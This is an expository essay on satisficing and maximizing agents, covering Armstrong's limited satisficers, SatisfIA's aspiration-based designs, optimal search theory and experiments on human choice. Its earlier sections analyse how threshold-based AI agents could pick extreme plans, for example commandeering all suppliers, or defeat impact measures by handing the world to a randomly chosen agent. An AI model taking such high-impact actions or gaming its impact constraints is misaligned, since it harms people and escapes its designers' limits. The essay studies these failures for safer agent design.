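By 2015 Armstrong thought the real problem was that a threshold leaves the agent's behaviour undefined. His example is an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can press a button to make one paperclip, which is worth 1. Pressing the button meets the threshold, and so does any longer plan that includes pressing it. The agent could first write a giant work of Harry Potter fan fiction, or send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese. A plan with only a 50% chance of pressing the button also qualifies, since its expected utility is 0.5.

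Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) contrasts this definition with the intuitive picture of a satisficer, an agent that makes as little effort and disturbs the world as little as it can. The definition includes no limit on effort or disturbance, so a designer who wants such limits has to add them.

A commenter had already asked in 2011 what the agent does when it has two ways of reaching its goal. Someone replied, correctly, that maximizers have the same problem, but a maximizer rarely faces an exact tie between very different plans. A threshold creates a huge number of such ties. In the parts problem, the agent may place the standard order and do anything else as long as it still expects at least 10 parts, so it can waste 1.4 parts on average.

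### Choosing within the acceptable set

A selection rule settles what the agent does, and different rules lead to very different choices from A, C, D and E.

| Selection rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest mean | E |
| Highest chance of 10 or more parts | E |
| Largest possible delivery | D |
| Lowest mean | A |
| Smallest side-effect score | A |

An agent that picks the option with the highest mean is a plain maximizer, so its threshold has no effect. An agent that minimizes side effects needs the threshold, because without it the agent would choose B, which delivers too few parts.

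In reply to Armstrong's 2015 post, a commenter called Vaniver proposed a rule of the second kind. Let $u(x)$ be the desirability of a solution $x$, $u_0$ the threshold, and $n(x)$ a measure of effort and harm to others. The agent solves

$$\min_x\, n(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(x) > u_0$$

An agent that has to keep a room at the right brightness would then adjust the curtains. Launching a satellite to block the sun would also work, but it has a much higher $n$.

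No transformed objective reproduces this rule's choices, even if we count side effects as part of the outcome. The agent prefers A to B because B misses the threshold. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or E. Both gambles have means above 250, so both pass, and the agent now prefers the gamble with B because its average side-effect score is 46, compared with 46.5 for the gamble with A. Telser's investor reversed preferences in the same way, because a hard constraint no longer affects the choice once both gambles satisfy it.

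How safe the agent is depends on $n$. Another commenter noticed the tacit assumption that interfering with the world takes effort. If making ten paperclips and killing everyone is hardly more work than making ten paperclips, a measure of effort alone barely distinguishes the two plans. Even with a good measure of harm, the threshold still accepts options that have a small chance of a large payoff. If D were an ordinary lottery ticket with a side-effect score of 1, it would be the least harmful acceptable option, and the agent would buy it and almost certainly end up with no parts.

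### Armstrong's limited satisficers

In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong tried to specify low impact without listing everything that people care about. He proposed that, for many other goals $v$, the existence of a satisficer $S(u)$ with utility $u$ should make little difference to how much $v$ a $v$-maximizer can expect. The $v$-maximizer should also gain little by trading with the satisficer or changing the satisficer's goal. Finally, the satisficer should give little effective help to a $u$-maximizer and put up little effective resistance to a $u$-minimizer.

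A commenter objected to the last condition, arguing that if a $u$-minimizer made it hard to stay above the threshold, a satisficer with a fixed threshold would use all its resources to fight back. Armstrong agreed that he wanted to avoid this behaviour, and said he was following the intuition behind satisficing more than the formal definition. He wanted the threshold to depend on how easy it was to increase $u$, as it does when people choose a reasonable target for a job.

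Armstrong's *Creating a satisficer* (2015) turns some of these conditions into a construction with two other agents, a designer and a verifier. The designer wants to increase $u$ and decrease $v$, but it doesn't know what either of them is, only that $u$ is easy to bring close to its maximum. It can only design a satisficer, which will receive $u$ afterwards. The verifier, which maximizes $v$ plus a very small multiple of $u$, then decides whether to allow the design, assuming that it will itself be released into the world later.

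A satisficer that increased $v$ would be against the designer's interests, and the verifier would veto one that decreased $v$, so the design should leave $v$ roughly unchanged. Since the designer doesn't know $v$, this should hold for almost any $v$, and Armstrong hoped it would limit impact in general.

A commenter, jessicata, replied that if no $v$ under consideration resembled human values, the satisficer could destroy those values without changing the expected amount of any $v$. Armstrong answered that this would mean killing or neutralizing people, which would make the world easier for a later $v$-maximizer to take over and so change the expected amount of $v$. But jessicata pointed out that the satisficer could get around this by handing the world to an agent drawn at random from a pool in which some agents maximize a given $v$ and others minimize it. With the right probabilities, the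 expected amount of almost every $v$ stays the same. The world still very probably ends up under an agent with inhuman goals, because the condition, as with the long shot, applies only to an average and allows extreme outcomes.

### Bounding expected utility from both sides

A lower bound on expected utility always permits maximizing, because if any plan meets it, the plan with the highest expected utility does too. Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) explores adding an upper bound as a remedy. The doubly bounded satisficer, which he defines in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, accepts a plan only if its expected utility lies between two bounds, $q$ and $r$. With bounds of 10 and 12 parts, the agent accepts plans A and C and rejects B, D and E.

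If the agent knows exactly what each plan will produce, it is equivalent to a maximizer whose utility is 1 between the bounds and 0 elsewhere. Uncertainty breaks the equivalence. Suppose the agent will see two numbers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and receive whichever it picks. If its range is a narrow band around ½, it can pick at random. If the band is around ⅔, it must nearly always take the larger number, as a maximizer would. For a band in between, it could take the larger number when both are above ½ and otherwise pick at random, which gives an expected value of

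$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac56 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac{25}{48}$$

Armstrong gives 19/48 because he uses ⅓ instead of ⅚ for the average of the larger number in the first case. His point still holds, since no natural utility function would lead a maximizer to this policy.

The agent can even have cyclic preferences. In another of Armstrong's examples, three actions yield 0, 5 and 10, chance removes one of them, and the agent must choose between the other two. It wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. Of the eight ways to fix a choice for each pair in advance, only two work. One takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, for an average of 5, and the other reverses all three choices. Changing any single choice moves the average out of range, by at least 5/3. The agent could avoid the cycle by taking 5 whenever it is available and tossing a coin between 0 and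 10, but nothing in the rule makes this preferable.

A commenter worried that the agent would gather endless resources to have a 99.999% chance, rather than a 99.9% chance, of staying within the range. Armstrong replied that the agent had no need to, because the bounds apply to expected utility. A 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of 0 has an expected utility of 0.9, which lies within a range of 0.8 to 1.

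He did concede a more damaging objection, that the agent can follow an extreme plan and still keep its mean within the bounds. With bounds of 10 and 12 parts, it could choose E with probability 0.004 and B otherwise, for a mean of about 11. It could also choose E every time and throw away all but 11 of the parts, for a mean of 10.99 and the full side-effect score of 90. Another commenter suggested bounding the variance as well. That would exclude the first plan, which has a standard deviation of about 31 parts, while the standard order has 2.6. But the second plan, commandeering every supplier and discarding the surplus, has a standard deviation of only 0.35, so it would meet a variance bound more easily than the standard order. Armstrong concluded that his design "isn't really any better" than an ordinary satisficer.

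### Using the freedom for safety

Some researchers see it as an advantage that the threshold does not single out one option. The SatisfIA project, which designs AI agents with target ranges instead of objectives to maximize, argues that such goals are easier to meet and so leave the agent free to meet them more safely. A plain maximizer can use a safety criterion only to break exact ties. The parts problem has no such ties, so the criterion would not change the maximizer's choice, but the threshold agent could use it to choose among four options.

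The argument depends on suitable criteria. The project's introduction, *Aspiration-based designs*, uses the working hypothesis that there are useful criteria largely independent of particular human values. Its examples include how much an agent changes its environment, how novel its behaviour is, and how drastically it could alter the world.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) proposes several such criteria. One measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, which it might learn by watching people do similar tasks. If the agent picks a single option, this measure is the negative logarithm of the option's base probability. Its value is 0.5 for A, 2.3 for C, 4.6 for D and 6.9 for E. This criterion also favours the standard order.

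Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these measures, because optimizing an imperfect safety measure can also have unintended consequences. They suggest making each option's probability proportional to $e^{-\beta g}$, where $g$ is its penalty and $\beta$ controls how strongly penalties count. If $g$ is the side-effect score and $\beta$ is 1, the agent chooses A with probability 0.67, C with probability 0.24, D with probability 0.09, and E with negligible probability. If $\beta$ is 0.01, it chooses E with probability 0.12, 120 times the base probability of E.

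Raising the threshold also leaves the agent fewer acceptable options. When only D and E are acceptable, an agent that minimizes side effects takes the long shot. When the threshold is above 20 parts, only E is acceptable, so the agent chooses it whatever safety criterion it uses.

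## Taking the first acceptable option found

When several options meet the threshold, Simon's chooser takes the first one it finds, so its choice depends on the order of search.

### The rule on a list

*A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) defines the rule for an agent that considers its options one at a time. The agent has a ranking of all possible options and a threshold option $a^*$. From a list $(a_1, \dots, a_K)$, it chooses the first option that is at least as good as $a^*$. If no option qualifies, it chooses the last one on the list.

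In other papers, an agent that finds no acceptable option takes the best one it has seen. *Search and Satisficing* (Dean, 2017) describes a car buyer who finds nothing suitable on the whole lot and goes back for the best car there. The agent in *Decisions over Sequences* (Bhardwaj and Chatterjee, 2026) does the same, but stops searching after a fixed number of looks. Taking the last option instead makes sense if earlier ones are no longer available, as can happen with offers for a house.

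The difference matters when no option meets the threshold, as when the agent in the parts problem requires a mean of 600 parts. An agent that goes back to the best option picks E whatever the search order, as a plain maximizer would. An agent that takes the last option picks E if it searches from A to E, and A if it searches from E to A.

Rubinstein and Salant point out that their version of the rule maximizes a very coarse preference. All satisfactory options tie, all unsatisfactory options tie below them, and position on the list breaks the ties. But this preference ranks whole options rather than outcomes, so it doesn't supply a transformed objective. The preference also leaves the choice among A, C, D and E entirely to their order on the list.

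### Whoever sets the order influences the choice

In the parts problem, an agent with a threshold of 10 on the mean takes A if it considers A first, and E if it considers E first. The side-effect score is 3 in the first case and 90 in the second, although the options and the threshold are the same.

Simon noticed that the rule predicts a specific choice only if we know the order in which the agent examines the options. We know the order for offers on a house, but Simon had no theory of which mating move a chess player would examine first.

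Sometimes another party chooses the order in which the agent sees the options. In *The Complexity of Shelflisting*, Yang and Dimitrov (2016) consider a shop that arranges products on a shelf for customers who buy the first acceptable one. If all customers start from the same end, the shop earns most by sorting the products from most to least profitable.

To see why, suppose a less profitable product stands directly before a more profitable one, and the shop swaps them. A customer's purchase changes only if both products are acceptable and nothing earlier is, and that customer now buys the more profitable one. The swap therefore never loses money, so the shop can repeat it until the shelf runs from most to least profitable, without knowing any customer's threshold.

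The problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known, if some customers start from the left and others from the right. Customers who maximize buy the same product wherever it is placed. A satisficer won't buy a product below its threshold, but the shop can still influence which product above the threshold it buys.

### When stopping early is optimal

Economists have shown that a maximizer may also take the first option above a fixed level. Dean derives this for a buyer on a car lot who knows the distribution $f$ of the cars' utilities but learns a car's utility only by looking at it. Each look costs $k$, and the buyer can always go back to an earlier car.

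Suppose only one car is left, and the best so far has utility $\bar u$. Looking at the last car helps only if it is better than $\bar u$, so the look is worthwhile if

$$k \;\leq\; \int_{\bar u}^{\infty} (u-\bar u)\,f(u)\,du$$

The right-hand side is the expected improvement. It shrinks as $\bar u$ rises, so at some level $u^*$, the reservation level, it exactly equals the cost:

$$k = \int_{u^*}^{\infty} (u-u^*)\,f(u)\,du$$

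Now suppose two cars are left. If the best so far is below $u^*$, the buyer should look at one more, since they can always stop after it. If the best so far is above $u^*$, it will still be above $u^*$ after the next look, so the buyer would stop then. That next look would be the last one, and a single last look isn't worth taking when the best so far is above $u^*$. The same argument works for any number of cars left, so the buyer should stop at the first car above $u^*$, and $u^*$ doesn't depend on the size of the lot.

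If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the integral is $(1-u^*)^2/2$, which gives $u^* = 1-\sqrt{2k}$. On a lot large enough that the buyer never runs out of cars, the results are:

| Cost per look | Reservation level | Average number of looks | Average utility of the car | Utility minus search costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

This buyer maximizes the utility of the car minus the disutility of searching for it. The buyer meets the first section's condition for calling a satisficer a maximizer, because search effort is part of the outcome and its weight is fixed in advance. The buyer's standard also rises as searching gets easier.

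Lecture slides from Columbia University contrast this policy with choosing in advance how many options to examine, which is not optimal for an agent that can decide step by step. If examining each car costs 0.02, the best fixed number is six. The best of six cars is worth 6/7 on average, so the buyer nets about 0.74, compared with 0.8 from taking the first acceptable car.

Dean notes that the level also rises with the spread of the distribution. If utilities are uniform between 0.25 and 0.75, the mean is still 0.5, but the level at a search cost of 0.02 drops from 0.8 to 0.61. A wider spread makes it more worthwhile to keep searching because the buyer can ignore the bad cars and keep a good one.

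Rare extreme options can therefore account for most of the expected gain from another look. Suppose each look in the parts problem turns up one of the five options, drawn from the base probabilities, and the agent values an option at its mean number of parts. Once the agent has found the standard order, another look improves the mean by 0.61 parts on average, and 0.49 of that comes from the one-in-a-thousand chance of finding E. If each look reduces the payoff by one part, the agent stops at the standard order. If each look reduces it by 0.4 parts, $u^*$ is 99.5, and the agent passes over A, C and D until it finds E, after 1,000 looks on average. The need for 10 parts does not affect this calculation.

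### What the derivation assumes

The buyer must already know the distribution of values. A buyer who learns about it from the cars may have no fixed acceptance level. Suppose there are two kinds of lot. Every car on a poor lot is worth 0.5, while on a good lot half the cars are worth 0.6 and half are worth 1. Each look costs 0.1. A buyer who sees a car worth 0.5 knows that the lot is poor and buys the car. A buyer who sees a car worth 0.6 knows that the lot is good and keeps searching, because another look gains 0.2 on average, which is more than it costs. The buyer therefore accepts a car worth 0.5 but rejects one worth 0.6, which is impossible with a fixed level.

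The cost must also stay constant. If each look costs more than the one before, the reservation level falls as the search goes on.

The level also falls if offers lapse and there is a deadline, as in Simon's appendix on selling a house. The seller's minimum price on any day should equal the price they can expect if they wait. Suppose one offer arrives each day, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the seller must sell by the fourth day. On the fourth day they accept anything, which yields 0.5 on average, so their minimum on the third day is 0.5. Working backwards gives a minimum of 0.625 on the second day and about 0.695 on the first.

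Some optimal rules set their threshold from the options already seen. In the secretary problem, an employer sees candidates in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and can only rank those seen so far. As Artinger and colleagues recount, the best way to get the top candidate is to reject the first 37% and then take the first who is better than all of them. The employer doesn't need to know the distribution of quality, but does need to know how many candidates there are. Maximizing the average quality of the person hired requires a shorter search.

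Finally, the cars must look alike before inspection. Martin Weitzman dropped this assumption in 1979. In his problem, each option is a closed box with its own opening cost and its own distribution of values. The same equation gives each box its own reservation level. The agent opens the boxes from the highest level to the lowest and stops when the best value found exceeds the level of every unopened box. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee describe this rule as the normative benchmark for sequential search.

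Weitzman's rule makes the order of search part of the optimization, and it favours boxes with a small chance of something very good. Suppose the agent in the parts problem can give up one part to learn how many parts an option would deliver, before committing to that option. The long shot's level solves $0.01\,(2000-z)=1$, so $z$ is 1,900. The levels are about 499 for E, 10.98 for C, 10.95 for A and 8 for B. The agent checks the long shot first and then E, although the long shot usually delivers nothing. It reaches the ordinary orders only about once in a thousand searches.

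### Rule of thumb or optimal search?

George Stigler's 1961 article on search used the example of a used-car buyer, who searches until the cost of searching further equals its marginal return. Simon complained in his Nobel lecture that Stigler had poured search theory "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". He argued that an agent that finds the original decision too complex can't be expected to estimate the marginal costs and returns of search too.

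Used-car dealers seem to set prices without such estimates. In a study of online prices by Artinger and Gigerenzer, described by Artinger and colleagues, nearly all dealers started with a high price, held it for a fixed period and then lowered it, usually by a fixed amount, until the car sold. Two almost identical cars at one dealership could have different prices because one had been there longer. An equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread of prices across the market, but the simple rule predicted how dealers changed their prices. Dealers also held prices for less time in densely populated areas with more competition, so their rule was adapted to local conditions even though they hadn't derived it from an optimization.

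Almost any threshold is optimal for some search cost, so the fact that someone uses a threshold is not evidence that it is optimal. On the uniform car lot, for example, a threshold of 0.5 is optimal if each look costs 0.125. Malakhov (2013), in *Satisficing Decision Procedure and Optimal Consumption-Leisure Choice*, argues that a shopper who accepts a satisfactory price automatically equates the marginal cost of search with its marginal benefit. If a low-wage shopper buys an expensive suit, Malakhov infers that the shopper is impatient and so has a higher search cost. But this infers the search cost from the purchase that the cost is meant to explain, which the first section ruled out.

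The optimal-search model implies that the threshold should fall as search costs rise, so it can be tested if those costs are measured independently. *Search and Satisficing*, by Caplin, Dean and Martin, reports a laboratory experiment in which most subjects stopped searching at a reservation level that changed systematically with the task.

### The regress of optimizing how much to optimize

Calculating $u^*$ takes effort too. An agent that economizes on effort should decide whether the calculation is worthwhile, but deciding well requires another calculation, and so on without end. The encyclopedia article *Satisficing Behavior* similarly objects that calculating a search rule is subject to the same limits of the brain as solving the original problem. Barton Lipman examined this regress formally in 1991.

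In the uniform car lot example, if each look costs 0.02, a buyer who guesses a threshold of 0.7 nets 0.783 on average, only 0.017 less than with the optimal 0.8. If working out the optimum takes as much effort as looking at one more car, the buyer should guess. But the buyer can't know this without comparing the two figures, which also takes effort.

At some point the agent has to follow a procedure without working out that it is the best one. This supports Simon's account of how agents decide, but it doesn't prove that their choices differ from those of an optimal searcher. Artinger and colleagues report that people approach an optimal stopping rule when they can learn from experience. A designer could also calculate the aspiration level once and build it into an agent that never calculates anything. Simon asked only that theorists make clear whether they are modelling the choice or the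 setting of the aspiration level.

The regress therefore refutes the claim that a satisficer must have optimized its own search, but a satisficer may still sometimes behave as if it had. When it does, its choices are as extreme as an optimal searcher's.

### The threshold, the order and the number of looks

In the parts problem, A to E runs from the option people choose most often to the one they choose least. The next table compares this order with the reverse order, and with a limit of three looks. If no option passes, the agent takes the best one it has seen.

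| Threshold on the mean | From A to E | From E to A | From A to E, at most three looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | E | A |
| 11.5 | C | E | C |
| 15 | D | E | C |
| 25 | E | E | C |
| 600 | E | E | C |

The threshold alone never prevents the agent from choosing E, and raising it only makes that choice more likely. If the agent searches familiar options first, it chooses an ordinary option as long as one meets the threshold. Limiting the number of options it examines prevents it from choosing E even when the threshold is unreachable, but only because E comes late in the search order. An agent that examines E first chooses it with or without the limit.

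Bhardwaj and Chatterjee prove that if there are finitely many kinds of option and an agent must eventually decide on every endless sequence of them, then there is a maximum number of looks it can take before deciding. Suppose there were no maximum. Then there would be sequences on which the agent takes longer and longer to decide. Infinitely many of them must begin with the same option, infinitely many of those must continue with the same second option, and so on. Following these shared options produces a sequence on which the agent never decides, which contradicts the assumption that it always does. The theorem gives no reason to expect the maximum to be small.

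The cost of looking limits optimization less dependably than a fixed threshold does. On the uniform car lot, dividing the cost of each look by a hundred multiplies the average number of looks by ten. In the parts problem, an optimal searcher keeps looking until it finds E if each look costs less than about 0.48 parts. An agent with a fixed threshold of 10 that examines the standard order first takes it even if further looks are free.

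## Testing for satisficing in observed choices

An agent's threshold and search order determine how extreme its choices are, but an observer usually sees only the menu of options and which one the agent chose. That is often too little information to tell a satisficer from a maximizer.

### Revealed preference

If an agent takes C when A is also available, economists say it has revealed a preference for C over A. A record of choices fits a maximizer if some single ranking of the options puts the option chosen from each menu at the top of that menu.

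When the record covers every possible menu, we can test whether the agent is a maximizer with a strict ranking by checking what Bhardwaj and Chatterjee call condition α. If the agent takes an option from a menu, it must also take that option from every smaller menu that still contains it. A maximizer with a strict ranking passes. To see that only maximizers pass, suppose the agent takes x when the menu is just x and y, and y when it is just y and z. From all three it can't take y, because it would then have to take y over x, and it can't take z, because it would then have to take z over y. So it takes x, and it must also take x over z. The choices between pairs therefore never form a cycle, so they give a strict ranking of the options. If the record covers only some menus, economists use the strong axiom of revealed preference, which requires that the revealed preferences contain no cycle.

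### A fixed search order looks like maximizing

If a satisficer always searches in the same order, takes the first acceptable option, and goes back to the best option when none is acceptable, we can construct a maximizer that makes the same choices. The maximizer ranks every acceptable option above every unacceptable one. It ranks acceptable options higher the earlier they come in the search, and it ranks unacceptable ones by their value to the satisficer. If a menu contains an acceptable option, the top-ranked option is the first acceptable one the satisficer reaches. Otherwise, it is the best option on the menu. The satisficer chooses the top-ranked option in both cases, so it passes condition α.

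Conversely, any maximizer with a strict ranking makes the same choices as a satisficer that accepts every option and examines options in the order of that ranking, best first. The two theories are therefore consistent with exactly the same records of choices.

In the parts problem, an agent with a threshold of 10 on the mean that searches from A to E behaves as if it ranked the options A, C, D, E, B. An observer would conclude that it prefers the standard order (A) to commandeering every supplier (E), although E is worth more than 40 times as much by the agent's own utility. If the agent searches from E to A, its ranking is E, D, C, A, B, the same as the plain maximizer's, so no menu of these options could distinguish it from the maximizer.

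Knowing the probabilities helps a little, because an agent that prefers 12 parts to none but takes A over C can't be maximizing the expected utility of parts. The agent could still be a quantile maximizer rather than a satisficer.

### An unknown search order fits anything

Suppose the search order can change from one menu to the next and the observer doesn't see it. An agent takes A over C, C over E, and E over A. No strict ranking produces these choices, but a satisficer that accepts all three options would make them if it examined the chosen option first each time.

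The same construction explains any record of choices. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, prove this for random choices too. If the agent takes option $a$ from menu $M$ with probability $p(a,M)$, a satisficer produces the same choices when every option is acceptable and $a$ comes first in its search with probability $p(a,M)$.

A similar problem arises when an observer doesn't know which options people considered. Epstein and Patel (2024) show in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* that if each person might have considered only one option, any distribution of preferences in the population fits any distribution of choices.

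### Observed lists

An observer who sees the order of the options can refute satisficing. Suppose the agent has no ties in its ranking and goes back to the best option when none is acceptable. If it takes A from the list (A, E) and E from (E, A), both must be acceptable, since otherwise it would choose the same option both times. It must then take A from every list that starts with A. If it takes D from (A, D), it isn't a satisficer of this kind.

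Rubinstein and Salant's condition for choice from lists is that deleting an option the agent didn't take never changes its choice. An agent that always takes the second option violates this, because it takes C from (A, C, E) but E once A is deleted. Satisficers meet the condition, but so does any agent that maximizes and uses the order only to break ties. Choices from lists can therefore distinguish a satisficer from a maximizer with a strict ranking, but not from one that is indifferent among all the acceptable options.

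The threshold can also vary at random. In Kovach and Ülkü (2020), *Satisficing with a variable threshold*, the agent draws a threshold, takes the first option on a list that meets it, and takes nothing if none does. Two axioms characterize the model, which implies that deleting an option never changes how often the agent takes an earlier one. Suppose the threshold on the mean is equally likely to be 10, 11.5, 15 or 600, and the list is (A, C, D). The agent takes each option a quarter of the time and abstains a quarter of the time. If we delete A, C's share rises to a half and the rest stay the same. If we delete D instead, the agent abstains half the time, and the shares of A and C stay the same. In a population of maximizers, C's share could easily go to A if we deleted C.

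Bhardwaj and Chatterjee give axioms for an agent with a fixed threshold and a limit on how many options it looks at. Two adapt condition α and the ban on circles to sequences. The third, replacement, requires that swapping one option that doesn't end the search by itself for another such option doesn't make the agent look further. An agent violates this axiom if it takes the third option when that is x or y and otherwise waits for the fifth, because putting z third makes it look at two more options. In this setting, maximizing over a fixed number of options is the special case in which only the best option is acceptable.

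### Thresholds that depend on the menu

Christopher Tyson modelled a satisficer whose threshold falls as the menu grows. In the parts problem, the satisficer might require a mean of 15 when only A and E are available and a mean of 10 when all five options are. It would then accept A from the large menu but reject it from the small one, which a maximizer never does. Observed choices can still contradict the model, because it requires any option that is acceptable in a small menu to stay acceptable when others are added. But Caplin and Dean point out in a paper on search and revealed preference that Tyson assumes the observer sees every acceptable option, not just the one the agent takes.

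In *Two-stage threshold representations*, Manzini, Mariotti and Tyson (2013) study a more general procedure. The agent keeps the options that reach a threshold on one criterion, then chooses the best of them on a second criterion. The threshold can differ from menu to menu.

If the observer sees only one chosen option per menu, this procedure can fit any set of choices. The two criteria can rank the options in opposite orders, and each menu's threshold can equal the chosen option's score on the threshold criterion. Every other option that meets the threshold then scores higher on that criterion and lower on the other, so the procedure selects the option the agent chose.

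Ties make the procedure testable. If the agent is willing to take either A or C from one menu, the two must be equally good on the final criterion. If it takes A and rejects C from a second menu, C must have missed the threshold there, so A scores higher on the threshold criterion. If it takes C and rejects A from a third menu, C must score higher, which is a contradiction. Manzini and colleagues prove that the procedure fits a record of choices exactly when such inferences never form a cycle.

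### Random search order

Aguiar and colleagues test satisficing without observing the search order. They assume that the agent has a fixed threshold and no ties, that it goes back to the best option when none is acceptable, and that every option on a menu has some chance of being examined first. An acceptable option then has some chance of being chosen from every menu that contains it. Under these assumptions, choice data from every menu identify the acceptable set, and two axioms characterize the model.

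Under one axiom, if an agent chooses at random among several options in one menu, it must sometimes choose each of them from every menu that contains it. Suppose the agent always takes a when a is available, but takes b half the time when only b and c are available. Choosing at random between b and c implies that b is acceptable, so the agent should sometimes examine b before a and take it. It never does, so the data violate the axiom.

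The other axiom applies the strong axiom of revealed preference to the options the agent chooses with positive probability. An agent that always chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a violates it.

Data always satisfy these axioms if every option has some chance of being taken from every menu, because all the options could be acceptable. Such data also fit an agent that maximizes with full attention but is indifferent among its top options and picks one at random. In the parts problem, the observer could learn that A, C, D and E are acceptable and that B isn't, but not that the agent's utility for E is far above the rest.

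Assuming that one distribution of search orders applies to every menu makes the model stricter, but it also makes the model a special case of random utility, in which the agent draws a ranking at random and maximizes it. This follows from the construction for a fixed search order, which matches each order to one maximizer's ranking.

### Recording provisional choices

A different approach is to record how an agent's choice changes while it is still thinking. Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, call these records choice process data. A switch from A to C shows that the agent prefers C, because it has examined both, and that A is below its threshold, because it kept searching after it found A.

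This is enough to refute satisficing. Suppose the agent switches from A to C when only those two are available, but ends with A when E is available too. Under satisficing, the switch means that A is below the threshold and that the agent prefers C to A. If the agent ends with A, it must have found nothing acceptable and examined everything, including C, so it should have ended with C instead.

The test is even simpler when the observer knows what each option is worth. In an example from Dean's lectures, a person choosing among options worth 2, 4, 6 and 10 moves from 2 to 4 to 6 and stops. Since 10 was available, the person must have stopped because 6 was good enough. If the same person chooses among options worth 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and moves from 2 to 6 to 8 to 10, then 6 was not good enough, and no fixed threshold fits both sequences.

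### An experiment with sums

Caplin, Dean and Martin used this method in a laboratory experiment with students at New York University. The options were sums of money written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". People prefer more money, so the experimenters knew which option was best, but the students had to do arithmetic to find it. Each menu had 10, 20 or 40 sums, and each sum had three or seven operations. The values came from an exponential distribution with a mean of about 4 dollars, and the instructions included a graph of the distribution.

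In the standard version, only the final choice counted and there was no time limit. The 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and fell short of the maximum by an average of $3.12 a round, or 17%.

Another 76 students did the choice-process version, completing 1,066 menus in total. They could change their selection at any time and were paid for whatever they had selected at a random moment within 120 seconds, so they had a reason to select a better sum as soon as they found one. The next table gives the error rates in the standard version and the thresholds, or reservation levels, estimated from the choice-process version.

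| Sums on the menu | Missed the best, 3 operations | Missed the best, 7 operations | Reservation level, 3 operations | Reservation level, 7 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 24% | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | 22% | 56% | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | 29% | 65% | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A satisficer that evaluates each sum correctly should switch only to a more valuable one. The researchers measured this with the Houtman–Maks index, the largest share of a person's selections consistent with the rule. Almost 70% of the students scored above 0.9, and 68 of the 76 did better than 95% of simulated students who switched at random. Students found the best of 40 complex sums only 23% of the time in this version, but their index for those menus was still 0.86, so most of their mistakes came from stopping early rather than misjudging the sums they had examined.

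To estimate the reservation levels, the researchers assumed that all students facing the same kind of menu had the same level, with random noise of about a dollar in each decision to stop or continue. Students stopped above the level and continued below it in about 86% of decisions for simple sums and 78% for complex ones, compared with 50% for stopping at random. Those who found a valuable sum early stopped early, so a fixed time limit that students set themselves doesn't explain the results.

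About 53% of the students also searched consistently from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they were less likely to find the best sum when it was far down.

### The conflict with optimal search

The students' choices only partly fit optimal search, which also involves stopping at a fixed level. An optimal searcher's level should fall when each sum is harder to work out, but should not depend on the number of sums on the menu. The students' level did fall when the sums were harder, but it also rose steeply with the number of sums.

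If values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 dollars, a searcher with reservation level $v$ expects to gain $4e^{-v/4}$ from one more look, so $v$ is optimal if a look costs that much. The levels for simple sums imply a cost of 37 cents a look with 10 sums, 24 cents with 20, and 8 cents with 40, although the sums were equally hard. The levels are closer to the average value of the best sum on a menu, which is about 11.7 dollars for 10 draws, 14.4 for 20, and 17.1 for 40.

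In the choice-process task, a new selection became less likely to count as a student kept searching, so an optimal searcher's level should have fallen during the round. Caplin, Dean and Martin found no evidence of this. A falling level implied preferences that contradicted the true values in 32% of cases, compared with 24% for a fixed level. They suggest that the students may have been following a rule of thumb, as Simon proposed. In everyday life, it is worth searching a larger selection for longer because people learn what is available as they search, and the students may have kept this habit even though they already knew the distribution.

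The researchers tested whether arithmetic errors alone could explain the students' choices by fitting a model in which people examine every sum but see each value with a random error. The fitted errors were large, with a standard deviation of 3.54 dollars for menus of 40 simple sums, but the model still predicted too few mistakes. For menus of 40 complex sums, it predicted that students would miss the best option 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time. Errors of that size would also have made students switch to worse sums much more often than they did.

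### Evidence from snacks, products and books

Other experiments record what people look at. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked the eyes of 41 hungry students as they chose snacks, with three seconds for each choice. The students first rated 70 snacks from −5 to 5, then chose one from each of 75 menus of 4, 9 or 16 snacks.

With a sharp threshold, the chance of stopping should jump from 0 to 1 once the student sees a good enough snack. Instead, it rose gradually and never exceeded 50%, even in the first two seconds, when the students still had time to look. The chance of stopping also rose gradually with the number of snacks seen, so the students weren't simply looking at as much as they could. A better fit was a hybrid rule in which the chance of stopping increases with both the time spent and the value of the best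 snack so far.

Pooling people with different sharp thresholds would also produce a gradual rise. But this doesn't easily explain why students who had just seen a snack they rated very highly kept looking at least half the time. Looking at one more snack takes about a third of a second, so they may have felt little reason to stop.

Stüttgen and colleagues (2012) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Satisficing Choice Model*. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose among products that differ in several features, and recorded what participants looked at. In their model, a product is acceptable only if every feature is, so a low price can't make up for a bad feature. The results strongly supported the rule of stopping at the first acceptable product, and the model predicted new choices better than a standard multinomial logit, which lets good features compensate for bad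 ones. This comparison doesn't show that the stopping rule would predict choices better than Reutskaja and colleagues' hybrid.

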